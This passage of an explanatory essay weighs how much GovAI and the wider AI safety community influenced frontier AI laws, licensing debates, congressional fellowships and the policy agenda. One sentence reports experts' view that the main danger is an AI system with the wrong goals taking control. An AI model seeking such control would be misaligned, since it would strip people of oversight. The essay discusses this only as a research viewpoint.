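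SB 1047 was an intermediate step. California's legislature passed this stricter bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Anderljung and colleagues had estimated in a footnote that 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million or more. Anyone could have made the same estimate from public prices, so the match is weak evidence that the bill drew on their paper.

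After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a report on how the state should regulate frontier AI. None of them worked at GovAI. Their recommendations included greater transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and the new law contains all three. *Frontier AI Regulation* had proposed them too, but so had many other people by 2025. The campaign group Encode sponsored both California bills, which makes it a more direct participant than GovAI.

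New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to changes that would bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. In its plans for 2026, GovAI mentions the two state laws only as new requirements whose effects on companies its researchers will study, and it does not claim to have drafted either one.

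### Licences

None of the measures in the table requires developers to get a licence, an option that *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed. Biden's order required companies to report their activities but not to wait for approval. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold but can release the model without permission. California's law relies mainly on companies publishing and following their safety policies.

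If a government did introduce licences, it would be hard to credit the paper, because the idea already had support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, two months before publication. The paper cites two American polls about approving AI systems in advance. In January 2022, 52% of respondents supported giving that power to a regulator like the one that approves medicines, and in April 2023 another poll found 70% support.

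The idea returned in 2026. Encode described reports in the New York Times and Politico that Trump's White House was considering an executive order that would require government testing and approval before companies released models. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, said that models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The administration was worried about cyberattacks, particularly those carried out with Anthropic's Mythos model.

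Trump then decided not to sign an AI order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, played a key role in persuading him. The approval requirement appeared in an early report of the plan, so the order he rejected may no longer have included it.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing only for the most dangerous activities, so the lack of licences in 2023 was consistent with their advice. By 2026 officials were discussing approval because they feared a specific capability. This was the kind of situation Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, but the proposal still failed.

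### A British law that has not arrived

GovAI's researchers have since put more emphasis on other forms of regulation. In *From Principles to Rules*, they recommended that governments start with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe, and have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies comply. They argued that regulators did not yet know enough to write detailed rules but could judge whether a company's practices were adequate. More detailed rules could follow as knowledge improved.

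In October 2024 GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held a workshop on a frontier AI bill that British ministers were expected to propose. A GovAI report the following year recommended a flexible regulator for advanced AI. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill, and the AI Security Institute still needs companies' cooperation to test their models before release.

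Britain was not the first country to pass such legislation, even though GovAI has its offices in London and has seconded people to the responsible department, and Leung has advised the prime minister since 2025. This suggests that personal connections are not enough to produce legislation.

### Proposals that remained on paper

Governments have done little with the more ambitious ideas about compute. No country requires several parties to agree before a large training run, or makes chip manufacturers limit how many chips a customer can connect. The laws also do not limit how much more computation a new model may use than the last one known to be safe, a precaution that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for the future.

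Of the four international bodies proposed in the DeepMind-led paper of 2023, only the expert commission has anything like a counterpart. Scientists assess the evidence together for the International AI Safety Report, and in 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI. Both resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Ho and colleagues used as their model, but people had been suggesting a similar panel for AI for years. No international organisation sets binding standards for frontier developers or inspects their data centres.

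## Did one research community gain outsized influence over the agenda?

People with ties to GovAI did a large share of the early work on regulating the most capable AI models, and in 2023 they probably helped decide which questions governments discussed. It is much harder to show that the laws would look very different if these people had never met. Critics who call the community's influence "outsized" often don't say which of these claims they are making, so its defenders can end up responding to a different one.

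### Three meanings of "outsized"

A group may do an outsized share of the work, but the size of that share depends on how the field is defined. The GovAI network held more than half of the leading places on seven joint papers, though that count includes only papers in which it took part. Its share of everything published about AI and society would be tiny.

A group may also have agenda power, meaning a strong say in which questions people discuss. Political scientists have argued about it since the 1960s. Robert Dahl studied power by looking at open disputes and recording who won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that some people are powerful because they keep disputes from arising. In 1974, Steven Lukes added that the most effective power shapes what people want. If a town council voted on whether to raise bus fares, Dahl would ask who won. Bachrach and Baratz would ask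 why nobody had proposed free buses, and Lukes would ask whether passengers had come to think of fares as inevitable.

Finally, a group may have changed outcomes, meaning that governments would have acted differently without it. This is the most important kind of influence and the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what governments would have done if GovAI had not existed. A group can produce most of the work and set the agenda without changing any outcome, if officials would have written the same rule anyway.

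### An epistemic community

Many critics describe AI safety researchers as an "epistemic community", a term the political scientist Peter Haas made well known in a 1992 article. He meant a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some area who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and preferred policies. He thought such networks mattered most when officials faced a technical problem they did not understand. In his best-known case, marine scientists and their allies in environment ministries persuaded Mediterranean governments to cooperate against pollution. Haas thought these communities could help countries solve problems, and he did not mean the term as an accusation.

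The GovAI network fits much of this description. Its members mostly agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities. Officials were uncertain in 2023, and several governments asked the network for help. The network fits less well on standards of evidence. Researchers studying future AI can't measure their subject as directly as a marine biologist measures the mercury in a fish, so they have to rely more on forecasts, surveys of experts and analogies with other technologies.

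Researchers also agree less about the subject itself than Haas's definition suggests. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, says they have reached no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety, even though the field's leaders have growing influence with policymakers. A footnote in the paper gives three examples of governance work: Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* and *Frontier AI Regulation*. Their first authors, Dafoe, Brundage and Anderljung, all belong to the GovAI network. One footnote is slight evidence, but it suggests that outsiders think of these works when they want an example.

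GovAI is only one part of the community that critics have in mind. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical paper about race and AI safety, includes researchers who work on alignment, interpretability, evaluation and control, as well as governance. Evidence that this larger community has influence therefore doesn't show that GovAI does.

### How Ahmed and colleagues studied the community

In the most detailed critical study, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues examined how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one epistemic community, with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

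Ahmed and colleagues examined four kinds of activity. Web forums and career advice bring people in and help them find jobs, forecasts estimate when dangerous systems might arrive, research papers propose technical remedies, and prize competitions pay people to work on problems the community has chosen. Each supports the others. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, take a job at an AI company because of it, and then read forum posts about how to make the company's models safer. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community is assured a lasting voice in debates about AI because its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

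Shazeda Ahmed, the study's lead author, told the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *Episode 101*, that the researchers started by looking at the FTX Future Fund. The fund was the grantmaking body of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whose exchange went bankrupt in 2022. She said the community was not very large when the research began that year, but it was very well funded.

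Some recipients had little interest in the funder's ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, about computer science professors who took a grant to skip a term's teaching without asking what the donor hoped to achieve. She had also met people who wore effective altruist merchandise and told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. She had wondered whether the movement would disappear by 2023, but it grew instead.

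This is good evidence that the community exists and recruits deliberately, but weaker evidence that its influence is outsized. Ahmed and colleagues say they did not explore parallel communities in depth, so their study cannot show whether this one had more influence than, for example, civil rights groups or the companies' lobbyists. They also started from a fund that supported effective altruist causes, which made them likely to find people who knew one another.

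The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors had looked for critical work on power that was struggling to find a publisher. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers as part of the process. The editors did this because earlier reviewers had discouraged some authors from writing about power. But it exposed the critics to a risk they saw in AI safety, that people who share an outlook will be too gentle with each other's arguments.

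Ahmed and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the community's claims were "gaining influence", but later writers have cited their study for stronger claims. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, says the community's culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits Ahmed and colleagues with noting the "outsized policy sway" of a relatively small group. Measuring that sway requires evidence from inside governments.

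### Fellows in Congress

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and the three senators helping him most (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) each had a fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for AI licensing, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of defence, state and homeland security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people to work in government, but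 many of Politico's sources called it a conflict of interest. Critics also feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding this influence "covertly", which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, a public call for applicants, said that fellows might work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks, and that the programme would pay for them. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* gives the cost of that year's group as $2,869,940. Anyone who looked could find the programme, but someone meeting a senator's adviser on AI might well not know that a foundation was paying for the advice, or what the foundation believed.

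Open Philanthropy has since closed this programme, but it also helped to start another, the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government offices. It gave the institute its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Politico's report is much better evidence that the community influenced the agenda than that it did most of the work in Congress, since a dozen fellows are a tiny share of the people who advise Congress. An aide can choose which experts a senator meets, write the first summary of a bill, and decide which objections to mention. Because Schumer's group was so prominent in the Senate's work on AI, four or five well-placed aides could matter more than 50 elsewhere.

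The AI policy plan that Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published in May 2024 gives a rough test of whether the fellows changed outcomes. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, notes that the plan made headlines for its focus on innovation but also had a section on guarding against AI risks. Frazier takes that section as a sign of the safety community's political relevance. It may be one, but senators thinking about AI in 2024 would probably have written something about risk without any fellows. If the community had captured these offices, risk would probably have been the plan's main theme.

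### When advice becomes capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it supervises instead of the public. Expert advice can lead to capture, as can bribes or promises of future jobs. An agency without specialists has to ask outsiders how a technology works, and the outsiders who know most usually work for the industry or with it. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing about financial regulation, described a version he called cultural capture, in which officials may adopt a group's outlook because they identify with its members, admire them, or know them socially.

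Kwak's idea fits the GovAI network better than the cruder version does. GovAI lends staff to ministries, invites officials to its events and trains people who later work for governments. According to its report for 2025, it also planned to run a 12-week online course in autumn 2026 for congressional and executive staff and think-tank researchers. Even if the course is excellent, whoever chooses the reading list has some power over which problems the students later regard as serious.

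GovAI's defence is that governments need the help. In the same report, its director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that expertise and staffing inside key institutions are "uncomfortably scarce". He is right, and a ministry that refused all outside advice would probably write worse rules. But capture is also most likely when institutions lack expertise and staff, as Anderljung and colleagues had warned in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

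It is less obvious who would benefit from such capture. The evidence that the companies did is mixed. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped decide what *Frontier AI Regulation* argued, and Jeremy Howard feared that licences would protect the largest labs. But the measures that governments adopted mostly require companies to run tests and to report and publish information they could otherwise have kept private. If the research community benefited, it did so by gaining attention, jobs and more money for its favourite subjects, as any successful group of experts does.

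To prove capture, a critic would also have to show that officials gave up their own judgment. The British government adopted a definition of frontier AI very close to GovAI's but replaced it within two months, which suggests that its officials were still using their own judgment.

Ahmed told Overthink that she was often asked whether the community had distorted the institutions it worked through, and that she said no. In her account, it had set up philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations and sent the results to the media and policymakers, as other groups had long done. She was more troubled by how quickly older institutions accepted claims that many researchers dispute. This criticism applies at least as much to governments and universities as to GovAI.

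### What the agenda left out

The most common complaint is that talk of extreme risks has pushed aside harms that AI already causes, such as police arresting the wrong person because of faulty face recognition. *Whose Safety?* argues that concern about catastrophe has set the scope of the companies' safety frameworks, which the companies designed without consulting the communities affected. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into separate claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and lets companies steer discussion towards the future. It then questions whether the talk causes these effects, noting that companies in many markets behave this way anyway. The complaint has some support in European law, where duties for the most powerful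 general models are already in force but legislators have postponed those for uses such as recruitment. But there is no evidence that GovAI's network wanted the delay, and the law covers both subjects, so attention to one did not exclude the other.

The joint papers also hardly discuss building narrow AI systems instead of general ones. This omission may matter more, and it is the kind in which Bachrach and Baratz would have looked for power. Burrell told Hendrix that she rejected the choice between rival grand visions of AI and preferred ordinary engineering. A system that only diagnoses a disease, for example, is easier to understand and control than one meant to answer every question. *Frontier AI Regulation* considers pausing or licensing the development of general models, but it leaves narrow systems out of its definition and doesn't ask whether governments should encourage companies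 to build those instead.

It is hard to blame GovAI for the gap, however, because OpenAI and DeepMind were building general systems before GovAI existed, and a policy researcher could reasonably assume that they would continue. Émile Torres, a critic who once belonged to the same intellectual movement, told Hendrix that the leading AI companies themselves grew out of a group of futurist ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and that without these ideas we would almost certainly not be talking about artificial general intelligence today. This claim about outcomes is much bolder than anything in the Politico report. If Torres is right, the important influence came before the joint papers, through the books and meetings that inspired the companies' founders. But the claim leaves out the commercial reasons for building a product that can do many jobs, which would have existed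 without these ideas.

### Was anybody else working on these questions?

GovAI's defenders can reply that its network was prominent because it started early. When the centre adopted its name in 2018, few people studied how to regulate AI models that did not yet exist. Garfinkel recalls that the most impressive systems of GovAI's first years were "more or less toys". When officials wanted answers after ChatGPT's release, these researchers were among the few who had some ready.

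Ahmed disputes the idea that the field was empty. She told Overthink that people had studied discrimination by hiring software and mistakes in face recognition for many years before the AI safety community adopted its name. Both accounts are accurate, because few people had written about frontier models but many had written about regulating AI. Part of the argument is over which description to use. A minister who asked how to make today's systems fair would have found plenty of specialists outside GovAI's network, while one who asked about the next generation of models would have found GovAI. Whoever persuaded ministers to ask about the next generation therefore had power over the agenda.

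GovAI was one of several possible influences on the agenda, and probably not the most important. The worry that machines might come to dominate people is much older than GovAI. *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish debates, cites research suggesting that national newspapers and broadcasters are often the main source of the public agenda, at least in countries such as Britain and Canada. Journalists and politicians also influence each other. In 2023 much media coverage concerned long-term risks and human extinction, which gave ministers a reason to ask about these risks whether or not they had heard of GovAI.

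Other organisations also reached the top of government directly. In a 2023 speech to the European Parliament, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*). The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had issued the warning in a short statement signed by many scientists and company executives. GovAI supplied more of the details. Once politicians were worried about the most powerful models, they needed a name for those models, a way to identify them and a list of duties, and *Frontier AI Regulation* offered all three.

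### Disagreement inside the community

People in this community do not all think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held what McLean calls traditional views, for instance that the main danger is an AI system with the wrong goals taking control, but more of the experts opposed such views than the interviewers had expected. Contributors to the joint papers also disagreed, for instance over which controls on computing power, if any, were desirable.

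The community's opinions have also changed. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used software to sort the community's discussions of AI risk by the kind of danger they described. Attention moved towards more tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, and GPT-4 had a smaller effect in the same direction. Most authors wrote about the whole range of risks, so the change did not come from rival factions.

This evidence weakens the suspicion that the community imposed one doctrine on governments. It does less to rebut the charge that the community set the agenda, since people can disagree about policy while agreeing on which problems matter most. Someone who wants licences for frontier models disagrees with someone who prefers broad principles, but both have already accepted that frontier models most need regulating. Most authors shifted their positions together, which even suggests a fairly united community,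 though one that responds to events.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that people worried about existential risk, by building their own intellectual institutions, escaped some of academia's faults but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from people with no reason to be kind. Joint papers provided a little of this criticism because most of their authors came from elsewhere, but those authors usually joined after a small group had chosen the subject.

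*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a remedy that would replace the community's reliance on trust and reputation with written rules, including public sharing of research materials and disclosure of adversarial testing results. Outsiders could then challenge claims that they now have to accept or ignore. The proposal suits technical research, where one team can repeat another's experiment. For the joint papers, publishing successive drafts and the comments on them would help more.

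### Companies, hawks and governments

The companies could make themselves heard without GovAI. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the American government in 2022, according to Lazzaro, about 24 times what Open Philanthropy's fellowship cost for the same year. The comparison is rough, since the companies lobbied about many things besides AI and a fellow inside a senator's office may achieve more per dollar than an outside lobbyist. Jacob Metcalf, the other editor of the *First Monday* issue, put the spending on congressional fellowships by effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits much higher, at $10 million a year, but that is still less than a sixth of what the five companies spent.

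Executives also had direct access to legislators. When the Senate began its sessions on AI in September 2023, critics complained that legislators were taking advice largely from the chief executives who hoped to profit. Sam Altman had proposed a licensing agency to senators before *Frontier AI Regulation* came out. Where the companies and the researchers wanted the same thing, the companies' support alone might have been enough to put it on the agenda.

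Other groups sometimes wanted the same policies for their own reasons. The Washington Examiner notes that effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to favour limits on exports of advanced chips. The hawks want to slow China's military use of AI and would presumably support the limits even if effective altruism had never existed. A researcher who finds that a government adopted a policy GovAI favoured therefore has to ask who else favoured it and how much power they had.

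Governments also rejected many of the network's larger ideas. No major law requires a licence to train a frontier model, and Britain still has no frontier AI bill. These rejections are strong evidence that the network could not simply get what it wanted, but they are little evidence against its influence over the agenda. They may even be evidence for that influence, because a government can only reject a proposal that has reached it. In 2023, American senators were seriously discussing licences for a kind of AI model that few people had heard of a year earlier.

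The network most plausibly influenced smaller outcomes, namely some of the wording of Biden's executive order and some details of the EU's code of practice. Such details matter a great deal to companies that have to comply, so this influence was real, but it was far from the takeover that the harshest critics describe.

### More advisers and a broader GovAI

The complaints of 2023 concerned a small field that has since grown, as the drafting of the EU's code shows. Bareis and colleagues describe the drafting as a sign of how far existential risk had entered European politics, since the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on the subject, to chair one of the working groups. But Bengio's standing comes from decades of machine learning research and does not depend on GovAI. The Commission also has its own research service, and Britain's AI Security Institute can test models itself.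 As governments gain more sources of advice, each adviser becomes easier to replace and should have less influence.

Several of the new advisers employ former GovAI fellows, so not all of them are independent of the old advisers. A ministry could consult three organisations and hear from three people who had taken the same fellowship. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence that their advice was right, even if it was.

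GovAI's own research has become broader too. In 2025 its researchers estimated that large language models could directly affect 17% of workers' tasks at the average American company, and 47% if companies partly built the models into their other software. They advised on how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs, and helped compile a database of more than 200 surveys of public opinion about AI. For 2026 GovAI planned to study governments' military use of AI, and how AI might speed up innovation and economic growth.

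The centre still works on its original concerns, and its plans for 2026 include studies of how people might use AI to attack an electricity grid, spread computer worms or carry out chemical attacks. But its wider range of work makes it harder than in 2023 to accuse GovAI of caring only about distant catastrophes. That range also gives people worried about concentrated influence more reason for concern, because GovAI now gives advice on employment and trade as well as on frontier models.

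Some of this advice remains hard for outsiders to examine. In February 2025, GovAI held a closed reception in Paris on the role of third parties in companies' safety frameworks. That September, GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, gathered 10 to 15 experts to discuss Britain's place in international AI policy. Both meetings followed the Chatham House rule, like the 2017 Oxford workshop. The rule helps officials and company staff speak frankly, but it means outsiders can't tell where their ideas came from.

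GovAI has published evidence that many experts would prefer to share this kind of power. GovAI and the OECD surveyed experts on who should set the thresholds beyond which an AI system is too risky. The experts generally agreed that several groups should decide together.
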